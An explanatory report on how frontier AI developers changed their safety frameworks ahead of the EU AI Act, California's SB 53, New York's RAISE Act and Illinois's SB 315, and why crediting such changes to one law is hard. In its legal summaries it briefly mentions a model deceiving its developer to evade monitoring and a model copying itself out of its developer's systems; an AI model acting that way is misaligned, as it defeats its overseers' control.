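# Anticipatory compliance with AI safety laws and the problem of crediting changes to a rule

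## Which AI rules were coming, and when did each begin to bind?

Anticipatory compliance means changing a practice to meet a rule before the rule legally binds. Developers of the largest AI models have had many chances to do this, because the first laws on catastrophic risks from such models were public for months or years before anyone had to obey them. The EU AI Act sets safety duties for the most advanced general-purpose models, and following a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI ("the Code") is one way to show compliance. Three American states have their own laws: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315).

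Suppose a large developer puts a new safety framework, its published policy on assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its models, on its website on 30 December 2025. Several things could have prompted it. The most obvious is California's SB 53, which made such a document, which it calls a "frontier AI framework", compulsory from 1 January 2026. But New York's governor had signed a very similar law eleven days before the developer published its framework, and the EU's duties had applied to the company since August. The company may also have promised several governments in 2024 that it would publish such a document, or it may have had a new model to release and found that its old policy no longer fitted.

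The problem of attribution is establishing how much of a change a particular rule caused. This means comparing what developers did with what they would have done had nobody ever proposed the rule. If the comparison is only with a world in which the law did not take effect on 1 January, the December framework counts as something the developer would have done anyway and is not credited to the law.

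In the findings that open the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lawmakers wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that gave the RAISE Act its final form, contains nearly the same finding.

### Five dates in the life of a law

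At least five dates could plausibly lead a company to change its behaviour. When a rule is proposed, its text becomes public and the company's lawyers can start reading it. Passage by the legislature settles most of the wording, though a governor may still veto the bill. Signature turns the bill into law. The start date is the day a legal duty begins to bind, and enforcement begins on the first day an authority can punish a breach. The anticipation window is the period before the start date in which expectation of the rule may already change behaviour. This window has no definite beginning. For example, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, in September 2024, so developers had reason to expect a successor before SB 53 existed.

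| Rule | Proposal | Passage | Signature | Start | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | 21 April 2021, for the Act as a whole | 13 March 2024 (Parliament); 21 May 2024 (Council) | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| The Code | 14 November 2024 (first draft) | 10 July 2025 (final text) | 1 August 2025 (first companies announced) | August 2025, for signatories | 2 August 2026, through the Act |
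| SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 13 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | March 2025 | June 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 | 3 February 2026, as SB 3312 | 29 May 2026 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | Same days as the start |

Europe has the longest gap between when a rule begins to bind and when it can be enforced. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to *Safer and more transparent AI*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Its provisions apply in stages, and those on general-purpose AI began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). For the next twelve months the duties bound companies, but the European Commission could not investigate them, order corrections or impose fines, as Soares explained in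 *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). A developer that improved its procedures in spring 2026 was therefore already under the duty and was anticipating only its enforcement.

Those powers arrived on schedule. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would postpone other parts of the AI Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written during the negotiations, noted that the delay did not directly affect powers over general-purpose model providers. The Omnibus has since amended the Act, as Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) notes. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed that enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now request documents,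 obtain access to models for evaluation and order risk-mitigation measures. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The final text of the Code appeared on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties began, although drafts had circulated since November 2024.

FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* lists the introduction of California's SB 53 and dates an Assembly vote to 12 September 2025; LegiScan's *CA SB53* dates the Senate's final vote to a day later. The signed text names no start date, but California's default rule puts ordinary statutes into effect on the following 1 January, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the same date. Companies therefore had 94 days between the signing and the start date, and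 the Attorney General could sue from the first day the law was in effect.

New York's dates are more complicated. Legislators approved the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the governor had until the end of the year to act and could bargain for "chapter amendments". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes these as changes negotiated with legislative leaders and the bill's sponsor. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December, the date of the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). The amendments followed on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. They replaced most of the act and moved its start from the ninetieth day after it became law to 1 January 2027. The ninetieth day after 19 December was 19 March, so on a literal reading the unamended act was in force for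 eight days. It is unlikely that any developer planned around those eight days. The signature date is more misleading, because the law on the books that winter was not the version everyone expected to apply.

A researcher who took the introduction date of Illinois's SB 315 from a database would start the anticipation window a year too early. The bill dates from 24 January 2025, but Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement* records that it then made only technical changes to the Predatory Loan Prevention Act. A bill named the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act first appeared on 3 February 2026, as the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that a floor amendment then replaced the entire text of SB 315 with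 the new act, and that the Senate passed it on 21 May 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as signed, also has two start dates. Incident reports, internal-use reports and whistleblower protection begin on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements begin a year later. In early December 2026, anything a developer does specifically to satisfy New York or Illinois law is therefore still anticipatory. Neither law had been repealed by late October, when the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) described all three state laws as enacted.

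### Who falls under each law

The three state laws use the same thresholds. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers, but smaller ones must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each model. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

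The EU threshold is ten times lower than California's, at 10^25 operations, and has no revenue test. It is also applied less mechanically, since the AI Office can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it, according to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and keeps a comparison of the four regimes. A developer can therefore have safety duties under EU law but none under California's.

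The rules also differ in the harms they cover. The states define a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The Code covers similar risks and adds harmful manipulation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine bills, codes and pledges by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the EU regime covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any state law.

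### What each rule requires

| Duty | The Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Sent to the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Published | Published, "in detail" | Published, from 2028 |
| Report with each new model | Sent to the AI Office before release; public summary where necessary | Published | Published | Published, with machine-readable summaries |
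| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Reports on risks from internal use | No separate report | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly compliance audit | No | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Ownership and contact filing | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The framework is central to all four. SB 53 and the other two state laws require it to cover the same ten topics, including the capability levels at which a model might become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the security of model weights (the trained parameters) and the use of outside assessors. Under SB 53, the developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The developer must also comply with it, and a large developer that breaks its framework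 faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois raise the maximum to $3 million for repeat violations.

The report with each model is shorter and covers one release. A large developer must summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can put this summary in a system card or model card, the technical documents that developers publish with a release. The European version must also justify accepting the remaining systemic risk, but it goes first to the AI Office.

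The state laws define "incident" narrowly. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, death or injury after someone steals or tampers with model weights, and death or injury from loss of control of a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, all three laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours. The internal-use reports cover models used inside the company. In California, developers send these reports confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services.

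Some duties exist in only one rule, and these will be the most useful for attribution. Only Illinois requires a large developer to hire an independent third party each year to check whether it wrote, published and followed its framework. As METR stresses, this audit checks procedure, and the auditor does not have to judge whether the models are safe. Illinois is also the only one to require machine-readable risk summaries. Only the Code expects independent outside evaluators to test new frontier models, except those similar to models already judged safe, and it recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release. It also has signatories set a security goal that covers at least non-state outside attackers and insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems.

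Fewer duties are now unique to New York's RAISE Act. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* listed the 72-hour deadline and the ownership filing among the differences between the two laws, but Illinois has since adopted both. RAISE is still distinctive in the detail it requires in the framework and in giving a regulator power to write further rules. No major duty is now unique to SB 53, because Illinois also has whistleblower protections, which RAISE lacks. SB 53 stands out mainly for its date, since throughout 2026 it has been the only one of the three state laws in force. As more states adopt a duty, it also becomes less useful for identifying which law prompted a developer's change. Among the state texts, only New York's could explain a 72-hour deadline that a developer adopted in January 2026, but by August Illinois's could explain it too.

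### Who signed the Code

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show by other adequate means that it complies with the AI Act. On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral AI.

The European Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026, but by September *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 21. The best-known were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere and ServiceNow. The other twelve were Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias and WRITER. The firms no longer listed were small, and the large model developers appear on both lists.

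Elon Musk's xAI announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the safety and security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It left out the chapters on transparency and copyright, so it counts as a signatory only for frontier safety.

Meta declined to sign any part of the Code. TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* quotes its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, who wrote on 18 July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta did sign a separate EU code, on AI-generated content, in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026). TechInformed reported that no Chinese developer was among the first signatories of the general-purpose Code.

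### The earlier pledges

Before any of these duties started, developers had made voluntary public pledges that carried no legal penalty. Seven American companies made the first prominent set to the White House on 21 July 2023. The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, and 20 companies signed them, by CSIS's count. Those companies promised to publish safety frameworks in time for the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. A developer that met that deadline had a framework online almost eleven months before California required one.

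## Why would a company follow a law before it binds, and has this been measured?

Following a law early costs money, and a company that waits faces no penalty until the law takes effect. Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, name three conditions that make early action plausible: people think ahead, they have information about the coming rule, and they gain something by acting before it takes effect. Large AI developers meet the first two, since drafts of the laws were public and the companies employ people to read them, but the third needs more explanation.

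### What a company gains by moving early

One reason to comply early is to have enough time. A company with no safety framework could probably write one in the 94 days between SB 53's signing and its effective date. But a framework also commits the company to procedures, and some of these, such as hiring outside assessors or tightening the security of model weights, may take longer. A company that starts late can often still finish, but it has to pay consultants, take engineers off other projects or delay a release until the paperwork is ready.

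A company that sells in several places can also save work by writing one policy for all of them. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to any company that offers services in Europe, so online services elsewhere had to prepare for it too, as Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018) noted in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*. The three state AI laws ask for frameworks on the same ten topics, so a developer that has written one for California has done much of the work for New York a year early. These overlaps make it hard to tell from a framework's date whether the company complied early. A framework from autumn 2025 is early for SB 53 but on time or slightly late for the EU AI Act, whose duties began that August.

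A company may also have a political motive, volunteering for something mild in the hope of never facing something strict. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a form of deterrence. Citizens who want a law have to organise and campaign for it, and they do so only if the law would benefit them more than the campaign would cost. Suppose a pollution law is worth 8 to them and a campaign costs 5, so they campaign. If the factories first make voluntary cuts worth 4, the law would add only another 4, which is less than the cost of the campaign.

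Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on toxic chemical releases in the United States. Firms cut their releases more in states where conservation groups had more members, which the researchers took as a sign of a greater threat of regulation. That fits the model, but states with many conservationists may also have greener customers and employees.

Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, is less hopeful about schemes in which a government offers publicity and modest technical help to firms that meet environmental goals. Governments may fall back on such schemes because political opposition has made a tax impossible, in which case a voluntary programme can be a sign that the threat of a law is weak.

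Innes and Sam (2008) list other motives for voluntary cuts, including fear of liability, boycotts and inspections. They also include the possibility that a firm wants tighter standards because they would raise its rivals' costs. So the same early change could come from a company trying to stop a law or from one hoping for it.

### Reasons to wait, or to do the opposite

A company that complies early risks that the bill will die, as California's SB 1047 did, or that its text will change. New York's amendments replaced most of the RAISE Act three months after the governor signed it, so anyone who had followed the first version would have had to check everything again. SB 53 also gives large developers a reason to avoid ambitious early promises, because it penalises them for breaking their own frameworks. A promise made in 2025 becomes enforceable on 1 January 2026 unless the company softens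 it first.

People can also use the time before a law takes effect to do what it will forbid. In the spring of 1999, after North Carolina's regulators had proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners hurried to drain them. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) cites a newspaper report that within a few months they had developed 15 to 20 times as much wetland as in a normal year. An AI developer could similarly release a model in December to avoid owing a report on it in January, or keep a training run just under 10^26 operations.

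### A worked example

Suppose that early compliance costs a company 6 (in millions of dollars, say) and rushed compliance, once a law has passed, costs 10. A company that waits pays the 10 only if the law passes. If the chance of that is p, waiting costs 10p on average, and moving early is cheaper when

10p > 6, or p > 0.6.

Suppose two legislatures are considering bills that the same policy would satisfy. The first bill has a 0.5 chance of passing and the second, independently, a 0.4 chance. Waiting would cost 5 on average with only the first bill and 4 with only the second. Both are below 6, so neither bill alone would lead the company to adopt the policy early. But the chance that both fail is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the chance of at least one law is 0.7. With both bills pending, waiting costs 7 on average, which is above 6, so the company adopts the policy early.

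It is hard to say which bill caused this change, because the company would have waited if either bill had been absent. Each bill could therefore be credited with the whole change, but that would count one change twice. There is also a 0.3 chance that both bills fail after the company changes its policy. A researcher who looked only at enacted laws would then find a new policy with no law behind it.

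The 0.7 depends on the bills being independent. If the second bill could pass only if the first one did, the chance of at least one law would stay at 0.5, and the company would wait. Legislators read each other's bills, so the real figure is probably between 0.5 and 0.7.

The measure may also benefit the company apart from the law, perhaps by preventing an accident or winning a cautious customer. If having it early is worth 2, the net cost of moving early falls to 4 and the threshold falls to 0.4. The first bill would then be enough on its own, and the second would leave the company indifferent between acting early and waiting. This assumes that only a company that moves early gets the benefit. If a company that complied late got it too, the threshold would be 0.5. With a benefit above 6, the company would act even if nobody had proposed a law.

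A company may also adopt a policy in the hope of heading off a stricter law, and the value of doing so can be calculated in the same way. If the law would cost the company 20 and a visible policy lowers its chance of passing by ten percentage points, that reduction is also worth 2, and part of the credit for the policy belongs to a law that may never pass.

Uncertainty about a law's final wording makes moving early less attractive. Suppose that, if a law passes, there is an even chance that its final text will force an early mover to spend another 4. Moving early then costs 6 + 2p, and the threshold for p rises to 0.75. In the version with two bills and no benefit, the company goes back to waiting.

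Lueck and Michael derived a rule of the same form for behaviour that defeats a law's purpose. Under the US Endangered Species Act, a landowner whose forest is home to a protected bird may not damage its habitat. An owner whose forest might merely attract the bird is free to cut it down. Cutting the trees before they are ready has a cost, C. If the birds move in, with probability γ, and the government detects them, with probability δ, the owner loses the difference between the value of developing the land, B, and the value of whatever use is still legal, A. (Gathering pine straw for garden mulch is one such use.) The owner therefore does better to cut early when

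γδ(B − A) > C.

With a loss of 10 and a cost of 6, the threshold is again 0.6. A more likely restriction therefore increases early compliance when acting early satisfies the rule, but increases destruction when acting early avoids the rule.

### How early the change comes

The EU adopted the GDPR in spring 2016 and began to apply it on 25 May 2018. To see what websites did in between, Degeling and colleagues scanned the 500 most popular sites in each of the 28 member states, 6,759 after allowing for overlap, twelve times between January and October 2018. They retrieved older versions of the privacy policies from the Internet Archive and measured how many sentences successive versions had in common. Sites had two years' notice, yet about half updated their policies in the last month before the start date. Another 15 percent had not changed theirs since the law's adoption.

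The share of sites with any privacy policy rose from 79.6 percent in January to 84.5 percent just after the GDPR took effect, then only one more point by October. Anyone who began measuring in June would have concluded that the law had hardly any effect on whether sites had a policy.

The changes were mostly to the text of privacy policies. The average policy grew from 2,145 words in March 2016 to 3,603 in late May 2018. The average site used 3.5 outside tracking services in January 2018, and Degeling and colleagues found no significant change afterwards. AI safety frameworks are also public, so a researcher could compare successive versions in much the same way. But that comparison, too, could show only whether a company had rewritten its framework, not whether it had acted differently.

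Decisions that take longer to carry out can start to change years before a law arrives. Malani and Reif studied caps on punitive damages, the sums that courts award to punish outrageous conduct. Nineteen American states had adopted such caps, which make practising there less risky for doctors. Moving a practice is expensive, and a newly qualified doctor choosing where to settle has to think about liability rules for many years ahead, so a doctor who expects a state to adopt a cap has good reason to settle there beforehand.

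Malani and Reif used yearly counts of doctors in the specialties that patients sue most often, from 1980 to 2001. They compared states that adopted a cap with states that did not, from five years before adoption to four years after. When they ignored anticipation, the caps appeared to raise the number of doctors by 1.1 percent. When they allowed for anticipation, the estimate rose to between 1.5 and 2.6 percent. They also estimated an effect of 0.9 to 1.9 percent in each of the two years before the cap.

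The differences between these estimates are not statistically significant, and the estimated effect is close to zero in some versions of the model that allow for anticipation. The general pattern is still plausible, and it would mean that AI developers have several anticipation windows. A company might change the wording of its framework in the last weeks before a start date, but it would have to begin hiring and security work much earlier, when it is less clear which bill the company was preparing for.

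### Finding someone the law leaves alone

Degeling and colleagues had no comparison group. Every site they scanned was popular somewhere in the EU, so they could not observe what similar sites would have done without the GDPR. Their account is still persuasive because thousands of sites are unlikely to have rewritten the same kind of document in the same month for unrelated reasons. But there are only about twenty large AI developers, so a handful of updates in one month could easily be a coincidence or the result of a busy season for model releases.

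Another of their measurements showed weaker bunching. The share of sites that used encrypted connections by default rose from 59.9 percent in December 2017 to 80.2 percent in November 2018. There was a small bump around the GDPR's start date, but most of the rise continued an older trend. Someone who compared only the before and after figures would wrongly credit the law with all of it.

Alpert (2016), in *The Anticipatory Effects of Medicare Part D on Drug Utilization*, had much better comparisons. Medicare, the American public health insurance for people aged 65 and over, did not generally cover outpatient prescription drugs until 1 January 2006. The law that created this coverage, called Part D, dates from 8 December 2003. For two years, older people could see that drugs were about to become cheaper, which gave them a reason to delay starting drugs that could wait, such as those for cholesterol,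 but not drugs they couldn't sensibly put off, such as antibiotics.

Alpert compared drugs for chronic illnesses with drugs for acute ones, using survey records from 2001 to 2006. Among people aged 66 to 74, prescriptions fell by about 6 percent after Part D became law, or 1.6 per person per year, relative to the earlier trend. Chronic drugs accounted for the whole fall. People aged 50 to 58, who were years away from Medicare, showed no such change. The fall was larger, at 2.2 prescriptions, among people without drug insurance from an employer, and too small to distinguish from zero among those who had it and so had little need of Part D. A temporary discount card lowered some prices from June 2004, but this should have raised drug use.

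Accounting for the dip changes the estimate of the law's effect. If only the start date is considered, Part D seems to have added 3.0 prescriptions per person in its first year. When Alpert treated the two years of waiting separately, the estimate fell to 0.9 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The law had looked more effective than it was because patients had delayed some prescriptions until after the start date. Doctors who responded before a damages cap took effect made the cap look less effective, because part of the increase was already in the "before" figures.

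Frontier AI offers few comparisons of this kind. The three state laws share the same thresholds, so a developer that meets them for one law meets them for all three, and smaller companies differ from it in money, staff and models. The closest equivalent to an antibiotic would be a safety practice that no law mentions, but a company that reorganises its safety work for one law may well change its other practices at the same time.

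Researchers can also compare people who face different probabilities of being restricted by the same law. Lueck and Michael did this with the red-cockaded woodpecker, which nests in mature pines and rarely travels more than 15 miles to find a new home. The Endangered Species Act had covered the bird for years, but forest owners didn't know whether woodpeckers would settle on their land and trigger the restrictions. By the study's figures, protecting a single colony could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber.

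The data came from government surveys of 1,199 privately owned plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. For a 50-year-old stand with no colonies within 15 miles, the estimated chance that the owner would harvest it during those years was 44.1 percent. With 171 colonies nearby, the average for the part of the state with the most birds, it was 50.9 percent. Owners there also cut their trees about three years younger than owners in areas with few birds. The effect was not statistically significant when Lueck and Michael counted only colonies within five miles, possibly because restrictions already kept some of those owners from cutting.

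Zhang similarly found in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* that owners close to known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut their timber, and to clear-cut it. But the behaviour seems to have faded, since Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of it in the 1990s. By then the government had drafted guidelines that roughly halved the area an owner had to protect for each colony. From 1995 it also promised no further restrictions to owners who looked after the birds they already had. Under the decision rule, owners should cut early less often when they have less to lose, although other things may also have changed in that decade.

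AI developers do not differ in this way. No large developer could ignore California's SB 53, and the bill's chance of passing changed for all of them at once.

### Did the trend cause the law?

A change that comes before a law may have helped cause the law. Malani and Reif say they have no clean test to distinguish this from anticipation, so they argue from history. Notorious cases outside medicine, such as a jury's award of $2.7 million to a woman who had spilled McDonald's coffee on herself, prompted the campaigns for punitive damage caps. The doctors' lobby was concentrating on other reforms. The number of doctors was also rising before the caps, whereas it should have been falling if legislators had been responding to a shortage.

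Malani and Reif argue that doctors could have seen a cap coming. As evidence, they counted 84 articles that mentioned "tort reform" in two large Pennsylvania newspapers in the four years before the state adopted its cap in January 1997. Pennsylvania is an awkward example because it is one of the states they drop from their preferred estimate. They drop it because its cap was aimed at medical cases and may have been a response to the supply of doctors.

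The problem is smaller for Part D, because its passage came as a surprise. Congress had debated drug coverage for almost two decades, and the bill passed the House by 220 votes to 215 and the Senate by 54 to 44. Patients had little reason to postpone treatment before December 2003, so the window has a fairly clear beginning. Even two months after the signing, a poll found that only 32 percent of people aged 65 or over knew the bill had become law, though Alpert suggests that their doctors and relatives may have been better informed.

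Neither defence works well for frontier AI. When California's lawmakers drafted the duty in SB 53, they plainly had existing practice in mind, since they wrote into the law that the major developers already had safety frameworks. The law was also not a surprise. It followed a veto and months of public argument, so there is no date before which developers can be assumed to have known nothing about it.

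### When more than one rule is in view

Lueck and Michael chose North Carolina partly because no other endangered species policy complicated the analysis there. On the Pacific coast, salmon, spotted owls and marbled murrelets share the same forests, so it would be hard to tell which species had worried a particular landowner.

The GDPR study has a similar complication. Degeling and colleagues found that the share of sites with a cookie notice rose from 46.1 to 62.1 percent between January and May 2018, the most visible change they recorded. But an EU directive adopted in 2009 had already obliged member states to require consent for most cookies, so some of those sites may have been complying late with the older rule.

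The case most like frontier AI is American metal finishing, whose mostly small firms faced a threatened rule and a voluntary programme at the same time. In 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed new limits on the industry's waste water. It proposed a stricter version in 2001, then exempted metal finishers in 2003, after its analysis showed that the rule would close half of the independent shops. Meanwhile, at the end of 1997, the EPA and several trade associations launched the Strategic Goals Program. Firms that joined promised, among other things, to halve their water use and cut certain toxic releases by 90 percent by 2002. The baseline year was 1992, so members could count improvements they had made up to five years before the programme existed.

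*Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2009) compared the air emissions of 199 facilities, 65 of which had joined the programme. Facilities with the most to gain may have been the most likely to join, so the study used each facility's estimated probability of joining in place of its actual membership. The programme had little or no effect on emissions over the whole period, although members reduced their emissions more than non-members did in the later years. The threat of regulation was associated with significant cuts by both groups, and both reacted strongly when the proposed rule became stricter.

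The industry had also been trying to replace the rule with something voluntary. The National Metal Finishing Resource Center (NMFRC) was set up to give members of the programme technical help. Its *Regulations Report* describes how industry representatives pressed the EPA for early talks. The agency then agreed to take comments on a voluntary "template", which the industry hoped might become an alternative to the rule. Maxwell and colleagues' model would predict such an effort. It is less clear that the effort worked, because the EPA cited economic infeasibility as its reason for the exemption.

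The industry's response could be measured for two reasons. The rule never bound metal finishers, so anything they did because of it was anticipation. Brouhle and colleagues also had a federal inventory in which facilities above a certain size had to report their toxic releases every year, whether or not they had joined the programme. AI developers have no such inventory. What outsiders know about their safety practices before 2026 comes mostly from documents the companies chose to publish, and a practice that first appears in a framework in December 2025 may already have been in use for a year.

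## What did AI developers change before the rules applied to them?

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is the closest thing to an inventory of AI developers' safety practices, though it collects only their published promises. It covers every public version of the safety frameworks of twelve developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Its 52 entries include 43 frameworks and nine companion documents, such as policies for reporting violations. Seven of the developers have published more than one numbered or dated version, and Anthropic has published the most, with nine.

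The corpus excludes developers that never published a framework. IBM and Mistral AI, for example, signed the Code but are not in it. They may well have frameworks, because signatories send theirs to the AI Office and publish a summary only where necessary. Companies also changed some frameworks without changing the version label, and Zhu found nine files replaced in this way. Most of the differences were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta deleted a few words from its framework's scope, so the framework no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones.

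Zhu's dates look reliable. Anthropic's version history (2026) gives the same date as Zhu for every version up to 3.3, and the later documents from xAI and OpenAI carry the dates Zhu lists.

All twelve developers published their first framework before any of the four rules began to apply. Anthropic was first, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind, Naver and Magic between May and July 2024. The other seven published theirs within two weeks of each other in February 2025. NVIDIA was last, 166 days before the EU's duties began. If a law prompted any of these first frameworks, it did so while it was still a draft or its deadline was still distant.

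The table lists the main publications since then with the closest legal date for each. The last column gives the rule, if any, that the company itself connected with the publication.

| Published | Document | Closest legal date | Link to a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 17 February 2025 | Seven first frameworks; Google DeepMind's version 2.0 | SB 53 proposed on 7 January; RAISE Act proposed in March | Timing only |
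| 20 August 2025 | xAI's first final framework | EU duties began 18 days earlier | Timing only |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind's version 3.0 | Governor signed SB 53 7 days later | Timing only |
| 4 December 2025 | Anthropic's policy on reporting non-compliance | Governor signed RAISE Act 15 days later | Timing only |
| 19 December 2025 | Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Governor signed RAISE Act the same day | Company named SB 53 |
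| 30 December 2025 | xAI's renamed framework | SB 53 began 2 days later | Company named SB 53 |
| February 2026 | Microsoft's second version | Illinois bill proposed the same month | Company named the Code, SB 53 and RAISE |
| 7 April 2026 | Meta's second version | Governor signed RAISE amendments 11 days earlier | Timing only |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | SB 315 passed the next day | Company named SB 53 and the Code |
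| 30 June 2026 | xAI's rewritten framework | Governor signed SB 315 6 days later | Company cited the Code |
| 7 July 2026 | Naver's version 2.0 | Governor signed SB 315 the day before | Timing only |

### How little a nearby date proves

In five rows the company named a rule, but xAI's document of 30 December is the only one whose closest legal date belongs to a rule the company named. Anthropic released its compliance framework on the Friday that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). A researcher matching dates would connect the two, but Anthropic had written the framework for California.

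Each of the four rules has several dates, so a document can easily fall near one by coincidence. Between 1 July 2025 and 30 June 2026, 230 of the 365 days were within two weeks of a day when one of the rules was proposed, passed, signed or took effect. A document published on a random day that year therefore had a 63 percent chance of appearing to respond to one of the rules.

The timing of a change can be misleading about its cause. Naver, a Korean company, published its second framework one day after Illinois's governor signed SB 315, but the law is very unlikely to have influenced it. Naver said in its press release that it was replacing a single performance-based criterion with separate criteria for context, use case and impact.

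Tech Jack Solutions noted a similar coincidence in May 2026, when OpenAI published its framework a day after the Illinois House passed its audit bill, but said the timing might mean nothing. OpenAI almost certainly began writing the document before the vote. It could have been following the bill since February, but it named California and the EU, not Illinois.

Anthropic's policy on reporting non-compliance is closest in time to the signing of New York's RAISE Act, but that act has no whistleblower protection, and the policy's content more closely matches California's law.

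### Companies that named a law

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework 13 days before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described Anthropic as the first major AI company to set out such plans before the law took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. It also explains how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents.

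When Anthropic announced the framework, it cited SB 53's publication requirement as the reason for releasing it, but added that much of the framework grew out of practices it had followed for years. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had set out its approach to extreme risks since 2023. The company said it would keep the RSP as a voluntary policy and use the new document for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". By this account, the law led Anthropic to produce a new document, but most of the practices in it were not a result of the law.

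Anthropic had a stake in the claim that responsible developers already did these things. It had endorsed SB 53 and wanted a similar federal law, and the claim made both look reasonable. Readers can no longer check the original text because, according to Zhu, Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions from the portal that hosts the framework. The fourth version, from July 2026, lists what changed in each.

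xAI's document followed on 30 December. xAI (2025) stated near the top that it complied with SB 53 and copied the law's definition of catastrophic risk into a footnote. The company had also changed the title from "Risk Management Framework" to "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", which is close to the law's own term.

The commitments themselves changed less. Zhu compared the frameworks one commitment at a time and counted a change as material if it affected, for example, the strength of a promise or what triggers it. Anthropic's Claude models helped classify the changes, and some judgements were close, so the counts are approximate. Zhu found nine material changes in xAI's framework between August and December. Five were additions, and most of the 43 existing commitments stayed the same.

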